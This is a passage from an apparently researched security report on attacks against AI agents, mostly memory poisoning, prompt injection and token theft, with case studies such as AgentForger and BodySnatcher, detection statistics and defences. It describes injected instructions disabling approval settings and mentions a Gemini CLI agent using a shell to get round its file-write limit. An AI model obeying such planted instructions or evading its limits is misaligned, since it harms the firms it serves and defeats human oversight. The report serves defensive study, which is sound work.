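| Records agent answers the payment agent | This is the supplier's account | The records agent | Whether anyone confirmed the change |
| Payment agent sends £7,400 | Pay this account | The payment agent, by its access token | Whether the firm meant to pay this account |

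Every authentication in the table is correct, and the attacker controls none of the three agents. The account number was still wrong when it arrived. A valid signature confirms that the records agent sent the number, but doesn't confirm that the number is right.

The claim also becomes more convincing as it passes between agents. The email came from a stranger, but the payment agent receives the claim as an entry from the firm's own records. If it asked the mailbox agent for confirmation, it would get the same answer, because both answers depend on the same email. Delegation tokens that only narrow authority at each handover could stop the mailbox agent from making payments itself, but the payment agent would still be authorized to make this one. To catch the fraud, the payment agent or the software around it would need information showing that the number came from a domain the firm had never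 dealt with.

### How far the operating-system comparison goes

Li and colleagues argue that these are old faults in a new setting. A coding agent manages files, starts programs and keeps data between sessions, much as an operating system does. The researchers took 116 standard operating-system mechanisms from textbooks and looked for each in today's agents. Only 11 had a close equivalent. Another 26 existed, but their protection depended on the model's cooperation or on a check the agent could bypass. Sixty-five, mostly protections, were missing. Most of these verdicts come from documentation and analysis, but when the researchers tested 25 of the mechanisms, they had to change only two verdicts.

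Seen this way, memory injection is tampering with a data store that has no integrity protection, and prompt injection is untrusted input taking control of what a program does next. Giving a sub-agent all its parent's authority breaks the long-standing rule that a program should have only the access it needs. The comparison also suggests a remedy, the reference monitor, which checks every access, can't be bypassed or altered by programs, and is simple enough to verify. Current agents don't meet this standard. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the working folder, but in all five runs the model used a command shell to write the file there. An operating system would normally apply the same rule whichever tool the program used.

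The comparison is weakest at the model itself. A conventional processor can block execution in an area of memory set aside for data, so a document stored there can't run as code. A language model has no such setting. Role markers are the nearest equivalent, and Ye and colleagues' measurements suggest that a model may give them less weight than writing style. Li and colleagues leave the model out of their map and treat it as the processor, but a model may follow instructions contained in its data. They conclude that protection has to come from software outside the model.

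Some operating-system defences rely on a trustworthy record of what happened, but an agent may be able to edit its own record. Li and colleagues added a forged entry to saved sessions in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. When the sessions resumed, each tool loaded the entry as a message from the user in all eight of its runs. An attacker would first need write access to the saved files, which an agent that can edit its own session files might provide.

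Even complete operating-system protection would not stop the £7,400 payment, because the records agent and the payment agent both act within their permissions, and no access rule contains the supplier's real account number.

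## Which of these attacks have reached deployed systems?

Criminals have stolen access tokens from hundreds of organisations since 2025, including tokens that companies had granted to an AI chat agent. Memory injection has far fewer documented cases outside the laboratory. Researchers have demonstrated it on well-known products, and some businesses have tried to plant advertising in AI assistants' memories.

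The table separates attacks on real victims from demonstrations on live products. It also shows what part AI played, because several incidents people describe as attacks on agents involved only the kind of credential agents use. It leaves out the two Microsoft cases, Storm-0558 and CVE-2025-55241, because neither involved an agent.

| Case | Who carried it out | What they misused | Part played by AI |
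|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | Criminals | Stolen tokens | The tokens belonged to an AI chat agent, which nobody manipulated |
| EvilTokens | Criminals | Tokens that employees granted by mistake | The attackers used AI, but tricked people |
| Vercel and Composio | Criminals | Stolen tokens | No reported manipulation of an agent |
| AI Recommendation Poisoning | Businesses promoting themselves | Assistants' memories | The assistants were the targets |
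| AgentForger | Researchers | An employee's logged-in session | The attack created a new agent |
| MemoryTrap | Researchers | Claude Code's memory | The agent was the target |
| BodySnatcher | Researchers | A shared secret and an email address | The attacker could command a company's agents |
| SpAIware | A researcher | ChatGPT's memory | The assistant was the target |

### Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies use to talk to potential customers and keep track of the conversations. It needs access to other systems, especially the customer records that many companies keep in Salesforce, so companies granted it OAuth tokens, which Drift stored in its own cloud environment. If the accounts-payable agent came from an outside vendor that stored tokens this way, the vendor would hold payment tokens for every firm it served.

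The attackers began at Salesloft, the sales-software company that had bought Drift the year before. Mandiant, an incident-response company that Salesloft later hired, found that the attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing source code, from March to June 2025. The Record reports that they downloaded material from several code repositories, added a guest user and spent months studying the Salesloft and Drift systems. They then got into Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud service and took the customers' tokens.

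*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google report, describes how the attackers used the stolen Drift tokens. From 8 August until at least 18 August, they exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. They counted the records of each type, then copied details of users and support cases, among other things. They seem to have mainly wanted more credentials, because they searched the exported data for passwords, Amazon access keys and tokens for the data service Snowflake. One stolen Drift token could therefore lead to break-ins at systems never connected to Drift.

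Salesforce received requests from an application that its customer had approved, with a genuine token for that application, so the attackers didn't need a flaw in Salesforce. They deleted their query jobs, but the logs survived, so companies could look back for unusual activity under the Drift connection's name and for unfamiliar network addresses. Of the 20 addresses that Google published, 18 were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

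On 20 August, 12 days after the first known data theft, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace. Salesloft at first indicated the attack affected only companies that connected Drift to Salesforce. But on 28 August Google confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised companies to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised. According to SecurityWeek, Salesloft's own connection to Salesforce resumed on 7 September.

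Google told The Hacker News (2025) in August that it knew of more than 700 organisations potentially affected by the incident, though accounts often say that all of them were affected. When Mandiant's findings came out in September, 22 companies had confirmed an impact (The Hacker News, 2025). The true number is probably in between, since some companies never announce a breach and some of the 700 may have lost nothing.

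The attackers used the chat agent's tokens without manipulating the agent itself, and tokens from any other program with many connections would have worked just as well. But an agent usually needs many connections to be useful, and a vendor that stores all its customers' connections together is an attractive target.

### EvilTokens

Criminals rent EvilTokens, a phishing service that exploits a login method called the device code flow. Microsoft and others provide this method for devices where typing a password is awkward, such as televisions and printers. The device shows a short code. The user enters it on a computer or phone and logs in there, and the issuer then gives the device its tokens.

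In the attack, the "device" is the criminal's server. An employee gets an email about a shared document and follows the link to a page that shows a code and a button leading to Microsoft's real login page. She enters the code there, along with her password and second authentication factor if she isn't already logged in. Microsoft then issues an access token and a refresh token to the criminal's server.

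These codes expire after 15 minutes. Older campaigns put the code in the email, so they failed if victims read it after the code had expired. Microsoft reports that the 2026 campaign requested a code only when victims arrived at the phishing page, which gave them the full 15 minutes.

The security company Huntress saw the first case on 19 February 2026, three days after EvilTokens' first public post on Telegram. On 2 March, it noticed unusual logins at dozens of organisations at once. By 20 March, it had counted more than 340 affected organisations in the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Germany, including law firms and construction companies. Most of the logins came from a few IP addresses at Railway, a legitimate hosting company, so they showed few signs that Microsoft's automatic risk scoring would flag.

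Huntress researchers told CyberScoop that the 344 victims they had identified were probably a small fraction of the total, which could be in the thousands.

After the login, the criminals concentrated on a few valuable accounts. Microsoft found that they used public profiles and company directories to find people in financial, executive or administrative roles. They then searched those people's mail for wire transfers and pending invoices, and sometimes created inbox rules that hid or redirected messages. In some cases they registered a new device within 10 minutes to keep their access. The finance manager in the accounts-payable example is the kind of person they targeted, whether or not her firm used an agent.

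Microsoft says the criminals used generative AI to write emails suited to each victim's job, such as requests for bids or invoices. Huntress found no two identical lures and infers that the attackers used automation or AI. EvilTokens also advertises AI features that find emails useful for wire fraud. But neither Microsoft nor Huntress describes an attack on a victim's AI agent.

Microsoft could not patch this, because the login method was working as intended. It recommends that organisations block the device code flow wherever they don't need it. It also advises revoking a compromised account's refresh tokens, but existing access tokens may keep working for up to an hour. Since these attackers often used that hour, Microsoft also recommends temporarily disabling the account. Huntress blocked logins from Railway's addresses for its customers and, according to CyberScoop, sent a policy update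 to 60,000 Microsoft cloud tenants, which it had never done before.

Huntress' *Microsoft 365 Device Code Phishing is Still Evolving* describes a second wave in 2026, which the criminals ran through a different hosting provider, BL Networks. Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, found a control panel called ARToken that shares infrastructure with EvilTokens. Users of the panel can run the phishing, keep their access, read the victim's mail and copy files.

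AI-powered device code phishing increased almost fifteenfold between the second half of 2025 and the first four months of 2026, according to Expert Insights' *Huntress Reports 1,380% Surge in AI-Powered Device Code Phishing* (2026). The figure reflects one company's view of the problem and doesn't show how many attacks there were to begin with. But it fits the other evidence that criminals now buy this kind of token theft as a ready-made service.

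### Vercel and Composio

Help Net Security's *The modern attack chain* argues that attackers used much the same method to break into Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, and Composio, whose software connects AI agents to other services. They stole an OAuth token by compromising a supplier, then used it to read data in Gmail and Google Drive. They then took over email accounts and used password resets and any credentials they had found to get into other systems.

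The article, by an author at the email-security company Material, doesn't give a number of victims and ends by recommending Material's product. It also overstates in saying that OAuth tokens don't expire. Many do, including the refresh tokens in the EvilTokens campaign, which lasted up to 90 days. Still, the sequence it describes resembles the Salesloft Drift attack, in which stolen tokens also gave access to data that might contain more credentials.

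Composio's breach is especially relevant to agents because a company that connects agents to other services may hold tokens for many of them. But the article doesn't report that anyone manipulated an agent in either case. It separately points out that an agent with broad access could follow the same path from inbox to shared files to other systems if it misread its instructions or followed a hidden prompt.

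### Advertising in assistants' memories

The best-documented use of memory injection on the public came from businesses trying to promote themselves. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described a practice they called AI Recommendation Poisoning, in which some companies put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages. The button opened the visitor's AI assistant with a prewritten prompt to summarize the page, along with instructions to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

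A visitor who clicked the button wanted a summary and probably got one. The request came from her own account, so the assistant had little reason to treat it as an outsider's. If the assistant saved the instruction, it might favour the company without telling her why when she asked for advice on something else weeks later.

Over about two months, Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, and tools for creating such links were freely available. Microsoft counted attempts, so the figure doesn't show how many visitors clicked, how many assistants stored the instruction or whether anyone received worse advice as a result. Microsoft said it had added protections to its own assistant, Copilot, and could no longer reproduce some of the behavior reported earlier.

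Most of the companies presumably regarded this as marketing, and a biased recommendation does much less harm than a diverted payment. But the technique closely resembles attacks researchers have tested, and a fraudster can try to get an assistant to remember them as trustworthy in the same way a packaging supplier can.

### AgentForger

AgentForger also worked through a link with a prewritten prompt, but its effects were far more serious. Zenity Labs, the research team of a company that sells security software for agents, found the flaw in OpenAI's Workspace Agents. ChatGPT users can create these agents for office work and connect them to services such as Outlook, Slack and Google Drive.

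An employee normally creates an agent by describing the job to a program called the Builder. She then reviews the settings it proposes, connects the agent to other services, decides which actions need her approval and tests the agent before publishing it. Zenity Labs found that a link to OpenAI's own web domain could supply the description, and that the Builder acted on it as soon as the page opened. Opening the link could therefore create an agent from a stranger's instructions.

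The victim had to click the link while logged in to ChatGPT. She also needed access to Workspace Agents and at least one connected service. Because she had already approved that connection, no new permission screen appeared.

In Zenity Labs' test, one click led the Builder to do the following:

- It created an agent and connected it to services the victim had already authorised, including her email.
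- It changed the approval setting for Outlook so that the agent would never ask before acting. The default was to ask before actions such as sending mail.
- It published the agent and set up 12 hourly schedules, five minutes apart, so that the agent ran every five minutes.
- It started a preview, which ran the agent on the victim's real accounts at once.

After the first click, the attacker needed only to send email. Each time the agent ran, it checked the victim's inbox for emails from the attacker, carried out the tasks in them and sent back the results.

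According to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*, the researchers then got the agent to list the company's employees, projects and regular meetings. It found a document about a planned merger, a board presentation that mentioned layoffs, and a file of staff pay. It also found a database password in Slack and emailed it to the attacker. In other tests, the researchers used the victim's identity to deceive her colleagues, for example by sending them to a false login page or asking them to approve a wire transfer of $242,500.

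### What AgentForger forged

The AgentForger attack forged a request rather than a token, using a technique called cross-site request forgery that has affected websites for many years. When a person is logged in to a site, her browser automatically sends proof of her session with each request to that site, including one that starts from a stranger's link. The site can verify the session but can't detect that someone else wrote the request. Websites usually prevent this by requiring a secret value that a stranger's link can't contain, or by asking the user to confirm.

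| | Token forgery | AgentForger |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker makes | A token that the issuer never issued | A link containing instructions |
| Credential that the service receives | False | The victim's genuine session |
| What the service fails to check | Whether the token really came from the right issuer | Whether the user meant to make the request |
| What stops the attack | Better checks on tokens, or a new signing key | Confirmation by the user, or a Builder that ignores instructions in links |

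An ordinary forged request causes one unwanted action, such as changing an email address, but this one created an agent that could carry out many more. The session was genuine and the employee was allowed to create agents, so the request would pass the tests of genuineness and permission from the accounts-payable example and fail only the test of intent. Replacing a signing key would not have stopped the attack, nor would tying the employee's session to her computer, because the request came from her own browser.

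Zenity Labs reported the flaw on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June by removing the part of the link that carried the instructions. Zenity's 23 July press release, *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), says that before the fix, the flaw exposed every organisation that used Workspace Agents with connected services. An attacker could have targeted any of them, but TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports that nobody detected any abuse.

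Zenity Labs also found a fault that let instructions given to the Builder switch off the approvals meant to restrain the agent. The published accounts of the fix mention only the change to links, so the approval setting might still be vulnerable if an attacker found another way to get text to the Builder. OpenClaw's maintainers treated a similar problem, in which a model could make lasting changes to protected settings, as a security flaw in its own right.

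The attack still depended on an employee clicking a link in a phishing email, a very common way of breaking in, so Zenity co-founder Michael Bargury slightly overstated the case when he said that attackers "no longer have to break in to steal your data". SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* likewise describes the forged agent as completely invisible to the company only under certain conditions, starting with a successful phishing attack.

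### Other demonstrations on live products

Cisco disclosed MemoryTrap, an attack on the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Cisco researcher Idan Habler told Help Net Security that the attacker's influence reached the agent's persistent memory and other places whose contents the agent treats as trusted instructions, and could then affect later sessions. Habler says the problem has since been fixed.

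He also warns that a single false memory could spread to other users and to sub-agents. The interview includes no measurements of this, but the sub-agents that Cai and colleagues tested followed a rule given only to the main agent. Habler advises keeping the agent's system prompt, which contains its most trusted instructions, separate from anything a user or outsider can change.

BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420) affected ServiceNow, whose software many large companies use to handle staff requests and computer problems. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that an outsider who knew an employee's email address could impersonate that employee to ServiceNow's chat assistant. This was possible because the software accepted the same secret at every customer and then identified the user by email address, without requiring a password or a second factor.

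The attacker could then give orders to the company's AI agents as that employee. Costello impersonated an administrator and had an agent create a new account with full privileges, which an attacker could have kept using. This attack was closer to forgery than AgentForger was, because the attacker falsely claimed an identity and the service accepted it. Like PraisonAI's default signing key, the shared secret protected nothing once one outsider knew it. On 30 October 2025, a week after Costello's report, ServiceNow fixed the systems it hosted. When the flaw became public in January 2026, ServiceNow said it knew of no attacks.

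The oldest of these demonstrations is SpAIware, from September 2024. The security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page or document could plant an instruction in the memory of ChatGPT's Mac application that made it send the user's later conversations to an attacker's server. OpenAI blocked the route by which the conversations left the application, but untrusted content could still cause ChatGPT to store a memory.

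Researchers have since reported memory attacks on most of the leading assistants. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, from August 2026, lists demonstrations on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried memory attacks on ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi. MemGhost is a borderline case because the researchers ran it against real agent software but in test inboxes they had set up.

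### Why criminals steal tokens more often

In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (IT Pro, November 2026), O'Flaherty wrote that attackers were not yet using memory poisoning widely, citing one practitioner, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia. One practitioner's view is limited evidence for a claim about criminals everywhere, but the claim matches the public cases. The promotional links that Microsoft found don't contradict it if "attackers" means criminals and not marketing departments.

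The difference makes sense from a criminal's point of view. A stolen token works immediately, so a thief with a finance manager's token can read her mail the same afternoon. Almost every company has accounts worth stealing from. A false memory is useful only if the victim has an agent with persistent memory and enough authority to do something valuable. The attack must also succeed at every stage, and the attacker may have to wait weeks to find out whether it has.

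Criminals can also buy token theft as a service. EvilTokens provides phishing pages, a dashboard and round-the-clock support, so its customers don't need to understand OAuth. Researchers have published methods for planting false memories, and anyone can produce the simple promotional links, but no known case of memory injection involves a comparable criminal service.

This could change as companies give agents more access to money and data. The criminals behind the EvilTokens campaign already look for people who handle invoices and payments. If agents take over that work, the criminals will have a reason to attack them. They might still prefer to steal an agent's token, because then they wouldn't have to mislead the model.

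The attacks researchers demonstrate aren't necessarily the ones criminals will adopt. OpenAI closed AgentForger in four days and ServiceNow fixed its hosted systems in a week, both before the details became public. The large token thefts relied on services accepting genuine tokens, not on a flaw of this kind in Salesforce or Microsoft's login system. Defenders therefore had to revoke the tokens or block the login method one organisation at a time, while the criminals could move to a new hosting company.

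The public cases also can't show how much memory injection has gone unnoticed. Huntress found the EvilTokens victims because it monitors logins at many companies and saw the same pattern at dozens of them on one day. Few companies examine their agents' memories in the same way. If the accounts-payable agent sent £7,400 to the wrong account, the firm might record the loss as invoice fraud or a clerical error, and the loss would then be missing from any count of attacks on AI. Microsoft found the 50 or so promotional prompts by searching for them, but a thief would try much harder to hide than companies advertising on their own web pages.

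## Are these attacks harder to detect than perimeter intrusions?

Memory injection is probably harder to detect for a firm that watches only logins, network traffic and permissions, because a poisoned record can do harm without making any of these look unusual. It is less clear that stolen and forged tokens are harder to detect. In the known incidents, attackers using them left unfamiliar network addresses, odd access patterns or tokens that the issuer had never made, and some defenders noticed these signs.

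People who call memory attacks hard to detect are often comparing them with prompt injection. The security vendor Forcepoint rates ordinary prompt injection as easier to detect because a defender can inspect the prompt, and memory poisoning as "harder because memory is hidden". Slides from a conference held by OWASP (2026), a software security non-profit, draw the same contrast between an injected prompt, which appears in the prompt log, and a corrupted memory, which is "invisible". Neither source includes measurements or compares memory attacks with perimeter intrusions. The experiments described below don't make that comparison either, because they test memory attacks against normal agent activity. The claim that memory attacks are harder to detect than perimeter intrusions is therefore an inference from the traces each attack leaves, and the evidence for it is partial.

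Detection can mean noticing that something is wrong or finding out what caused it. In mid-June 2023, the State Department noticed Storm-0558 reading its mail, but Microsoft did not establish until 26 June that the group was using tokens it had forged.

### What each attack leaves in the logs

Suppose four attackers each want the packaging supplier's £7,400. One breaks into the firm's network, one steals the agent's access token, one forges a token, and one inserts a false account number into the agent's memory.

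| Log | Perimeter intrusion | Stolen token | Forged token | Poisoned record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Failed attempts, or a login from a strange device | Often no new login | No login, and no record of the issuer making the token | The agent's usual activity |
| Network | Scanning, malware traffic or an unknown address | Perhaps an unknown address | Perhaps an unknown address | The agent's usual address |
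| Permission | Refused requests, or an account that gains new privileges | Allowed requests | Allowed requests, with whatever scope the forger chose | Allowed requests, within the agent's limit |
| Action | Unfamiliar programs, or large copies of data | Perhaps actions the agent has never taken | Perhaps actions the named user has never taken | A normal task with one wrong detail |
| Accounts-payable example | Security software finds malware on a finance computer | The bank gets a request in the agent's name from an unfamiliar address | The bank gets a request with a token that its issuer never made | The agent pays a real invoice from its usual address, to the wrong account |

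These are typical traces, and a skilled intruder may leave fewer. An intruder who uses an employee's real password also produces a normal-looking login, so a perimeter intrusion can be as hard to detect as a token theft.

Token theft can also begin with a perimeter intrusion, so a defender who can't recognise a stolen token may still catch the break-in that produced it. In the Salesloft Drift case, for example, the criminals had access to the company's source-code account for months before they used customers' tokens. An attacker who plants a false record by email doesn't have to break in first, so the email is the only earlier event a defender could catch.

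None of the four logs records what was in the agent's memory when it made the payment, so a firm could keep all of them for years and still be unable to explain where the wrong account number came from.

### What a valid credential hides

Perimeter defences mostly control who gets in. An attacker with a valid stolen token doesn't have to break through them, but the token doesn't hide where he connects from, when he connects, or what he requests.

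These details have exposed token thieves. The Drift attackers mostly connected through Tor, which few companies would expect a sales chat agent to use. The EvilTokens logins looked more ordinary. Huntress recognised the pattern because it was monitoring many organisations at once, while each victim had much less evidence.

Agents may make this kind of detection easier. The accounts-payable agent contacts the bank from one server, shortly after invoices arrive, for amounts below £10,000. A request from a different hosting company would stand out more than a request from an unfamiliar location or device by the finance manager, who might log in from home, an airport or a new phone. This advantage depends on the agent having a narrow job. A general assistant chooses its tools as it works and may use a new one every day, so its normal behavior is harder to define. An agent on a large cloud service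 may also change addresses often, and a thief can rent a server from the same service.

A forged token can be easier to identify than a stolen one if the issuer keeps complete records, because the forged token won't appear in them. But the victim usually can't check the token against those records. In the accounts-payable case, the bank runs both the issuer and the payment service, and the firm sees only a payment on its statement.

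In a memory injection attack, the rightful agent presents its own token from its own server at its usual time, so these comparisons show no difference.

### Harm inside a normal-looking action

Inspecting the content of an agent's memory can miss the attack, because the most suspicious record may not be the one that does the harm. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting altered memories while an agent is working, illustrates this with an agent that books flights. The agent retrieves several memories, including a decoy that looks suspicious and a normal-looking record that supplies a malicious payment address. A detector that scores the content of each record picks the decoy, but neutralising the decoy changes nothing. The harmful payment stops when the normal-looking record is neutralised instead.

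The defender can therefore test cause and effect by removing one retrieved record, running the task again and checking whether the action changes, then doing the same for each of the others. If the accounts-payable agent retrieves ten records for an invoice, the defender has to replay the whole task ten times, including the agent's actions and the evaluation of the result. The test can also fail when an attacker has planted the same false account number twice, because removing either copy leaves the other in place.

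Comparing records with one another has also worked poorly. Dong and colleagues plotted the embeddings of records in shared memories and found that the malicious ones their attack had planted were thoroughly mixed with the honest ones. A filter that looks for records with unusual meanings could not separate them. This is unsurprising, since the attack's final records contain ordinary questions and differ mainly in the reasoning attached to them.

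A July 2026 paper by Gao and colleagues, also called *MemPoison*, finds that checks at the moment of storage let in records that look benign and become harmful later. Some do harm only when the agent retrieves them together with other records, and some only when a trigger appears. A check that examines each new record by itself lacks the information needed to reject them.

The best evidence that these attacks can be detected comes from the order of an agent's actions. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, studied agents that look up stored information through a visible tool call. If an attacker plants a false memory to make such an agent email data to an outsider, the agent has to look up the memory before it sends the email. This sequence was rare in sessions that leaked nothing. An attacker can't easily avoid it, because without the lookup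 the agent wouldn't have the false information.

According to the abstract of *Forensic Trajectory Signatures*, a simple rule based on that sequence reached an AUC of 0.956, and a classifier using 19 features of the session reached 0.990. An AUC of 0.956 means that the rule would rate a randomly chosen attack session as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal session about 96% of the time. These strong results show that memory attacks can leave traces in an action log.

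Whether monitoring memory lookups helps depends on the agent's design. Some agents load their main memory file into every session, as OpenClaw did in the MemGhost tests, so there is no separate lookup to observe. The accounts-payable agent, by contrast, looks up a supplier's bank details before every payment, so a rule that flagged a memory lookup followed by a payment would flag every payment it made.

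### Weeks between cause and effect

After a memory injection, the harm may occur in a session that contains nothing hostile. David Kasabji of Conscia told O'Flaherty that an agent may act on a planted fact weeks later, "in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with".

A University of Calgary study examined how this delay affects security testing. Hadis Karimipour and a colleague analysed 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. Each attack was a trajectory, a sequence of steps that the researchers could follow from beginning to end. The study appeared in *IEEE Access*, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026).

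The colleague described the work in an article for The Conversation, which Stuff reprinted. They studied four types of attack:

- chain poisoning
- policy rewriting
- backdoor triggering, in which the planted content waits for a particular cue
- slow drift, in which the agent's behavior changes gradually

The researchers looked at how the agent behaved over time as well as whether the attack succeeded. Some attacks were hard to distinguish from normal behavior for much of the interaction. Slow drift and backdoor triggering in particular could get past evaluations that judged each step separately, and became apparent only through their effects in later interactions.

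Suppose a tester sends the accounts-payable agent a suspicious email, then immediately asks it to summarise the day's invoices. The agent gives a correct summary, so the tester concludes that the attack failed. But the false account number is already in memory, and the agent did not need it for the summary. Pulipaka and colleagues similarly found that, in their sleeper attacks, the memory system seldom retrieved a false memory for an unrelated request.

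The Calgary researchers also found that the danger didn't always rise steadily. In some trajectories, the agent's behavior became more worrying, then less so, before the attack developed fully. A security team that closes a case when the warning signs fade could miss such an attack. The researchers recommend judging the whole sequence, from the moment something enters memory to the actions that follow.

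The published article gives no miss rates for step-by-step checks, so it doesn't show whether those checks missed most of the slow attacks or only some. The researchers constructed the attacks, so the 2,614 trajectories can't show how common such attacks are in real systems. They also didn't run conventional break-ins for comparison. The article notes that a malicious link or a stolen password often takes effect quickly. But an intruder can also wait, as the months of access before the Drift thefts show.

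The token cases give some idea of how long detection takes. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens 12 days after the first known data theft. Huntress found its first EvilTokens victim three days after the service's first public post, and saw the wider campaign 11 days after that. These cases are too few and too different to support an average. They also include only detected attacks, which probably makes detection look faster than it is.

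The public cases provide no comparable interval for memory injection. Microsoft found the promotional prompts by searching two months of data, but didn't report how long any of them had influenced an assistant. In the accounts-payable example, three weeks pass between the attacker's email and the payment, and the firm may need several more weeks to learn from the supplier that the money never arrived.

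The delay can also help the defender. During those three weeks the firm has lost nothing, and anyone who finds the false account number can delete it before the agent uses it. Detection within 12 days would be early enough to prevent that payment, but much too late to stop a thief with a stolen token, who can request the £7,400 the same afternoon.

### When the log names a person

When an agent acts under an employee's identity, both appear in the log under the same name, which makes an investigation harder. The shared name can also hide an attack from software that looks for unusual behavior.

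Such software learns what is normal for each account. The finance manager works from nine to six and opens perhaps 40 documents a day, while her agent works through the night and opens 2,000. If both use her account, the software learns to treat 3 a.m. requests and heavy reading as normal. A thief who uses her token to copy her mail at 3 a.m. then fits the account's usual pattern, but would have stood out when only she used it.

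If the log recorded the agent separately from the manager, the software could learn two patterns, each narrower than the combined one. A nighttime request from the manager would look odd again, as would a request from the agent to read her personal mail. The problem therefore comes from how companies set up their agents, not from token theft itself. It also affects perimeter intrusions whenever the intruder takes over an account that a person shares with an agent.

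Logging an agent's actions under its own name would do little to expose a poisoned record. The log would correctly show that the accounts-payable agent made the payment, but an investigator would still have to discover that the account number was false.

### Why most alarms would be false

A detector that catches most attacks can still be hard to use if attacks are rare, because false alerts can outnumber correct ones. In Dong and colleagues' eICU test, GPT-4o with the general instruction caught 121 of 135 malicious questions (89.6%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 50 innocent ones (6%). Of its 124 alerts, 121 were correct because nearly three-quarters of the questions were attacks.

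A real agent would presumably receive a much smaller share of attacks. Assume that one input in 1,000 is malicious. Nobody has measured the true rate, so this figure is only for illustration. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 would be attacks and the detector would catch about 90 of them. It would also flag 6% of the 99,900 innocent inputs, which is about 5,990 false alarms. The share of alerts that are true is

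(0.896 × 0.001) / (0.896 × 0.001 + 0.06 × 0.999) ≈ 0.015

or about 1.5%. The detector is the same one that was right 98% of the time in the test.

The result depends heavily on the assumed rate:

| Share of inputs that are malicious | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 62% |
| 1 in 100 | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.15% |

The share of alerts that are true also depends on the false-alarm rate, which was measured on only 50 innocent questions. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.3% to 16.5%. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, 6.7% of alerts would be true at the low end of that range and 0.5% at the high end. For half the alerts to be true, the detector would have to flag fewer than about one innocent input in 1,100. Confirming that rate would require a test with several thousand innocent inputs.

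In the shopping task, the same instruction produced no false alarms on 50 innocent questions, though the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 6%. A newer model might do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

A firm can tolerate mostly false alerts if there are few of them and each is quick to resolve. Suppose the accounts-payable agent receives 200 emails a day and the eICU rates apply. The firm would get about 12 false alarms a day, which someone could review, and on average one real attack each working week. A company whose agents process a million inputs a day would get 60,000 false alarms a day and would have to automate the review or ignore most of them.

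Network defences have the same problem with rare attacks, because genuine break-ins are also a tiny fraction of all connections. The calculation alone therefore doesn't show that memory injection is harder to detect than a perimeter intrusion. But the work of resolving an alarm may differ. An analyst who gets a malware alert can examine the file or look up the network address in a list of known threats. With an email about a supplier changing banks, there may be nothing to examine, because a genuine email would read the same, so somebody has to phone the supplier.

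### A poisoned record has to stay where it is

Some evidence of a memory injection has to remain until the attack works, because the false account number must be in the agent's memory when the invoice arrives. A network intruder can delete their tools when they finish, but an attacker who planted a record by email usually has no way to go back and remove it.

An injected record is hidden from defences that inspect prompts and network traffic, but the firm running the agent owns its memory and can read it at any time, so Forcepoint's description of memory as hidden is only partly right. *MemAudit* (2026) proposes examining stored memories after the fact, using both each record's effect on the agent's behavior and anomalies in the memory's structure.

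Some attacks leave evidence outside the agent too. The promotional links that Microsoft (2026) found had the prewritten prompt in the web address. A firm that records the links its employees open could search its logs for addresses that pass a prompt to an AI assistant. In the accounts-payable case, the attacker's email may still be in the mailbox.

This evidence helps only if it survives in a recognisable form. A memory system may reword the false record or merge it with a genuine one, and an investigator may then be unable to trace it to the email. The record may also look plausible, especially if the attacker has spread the deception over several records, as in *MemIncept*.

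A reviewer can catch some false records without judging whether they look suspicious. The firm could compare every account number in the agent's memory with a list that the agent can't change, such as bank details that the finance manager confirmed by phone when she took on each supplier. A mismatch would reveal a false number however the attacker had planted it. This works because the firm can confirm bank details independently. It wouldn't help with a false note that the manager prefers to pay this supplier on arrival, unless somebody asked her.

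## Which defences protect an agent's memory, and what do they cost?

A firm can stop a false record before the agent saves it, limit what the record can do while it is in memory, or remove it later. Researchers have built filters that block most of the attacks they were designed for, usually with little loss of useful work. But few of the published tests involved an attacker who knew how the filter worked, and in one that did, the filter gave little protection. For the accounts-payable agent, the safest measure is software outside the model that refuses to pay any account the finance manager hasn't confirmed. This check doesn't depend on recognising false records.

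### Approval before writing

The simplest control is to ask a person before saving anything. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a common format for memory operations that includes this option. The software compares a proposed record with existing memory and shows a reviewer the difference. The agent can't retrieve the record until the reviewer approves it. If the finance manager had seen "packaging supplier: new account number" on 3 March, she could have phoned the supplier three weeks before the invoice arrived.

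Approval is off by default in memorywire. A busy agent might write hundreds of records a day, and a reviewer faced with them all may start approving without reading. To save time, an optional feature learns which kinds of record the reviewer always approves and then approves similar ones automatically. After 50 routine supplier notes, however, it might save a false one without showing it to her. There is no evidence yet on how well reviewers perform, though Munirathinam plans a study with 10 to 20 outside operators. A firm could reduce the work by requiring approval only for important records, such as changes to bank details.

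### SENTINEL and forged reasoning

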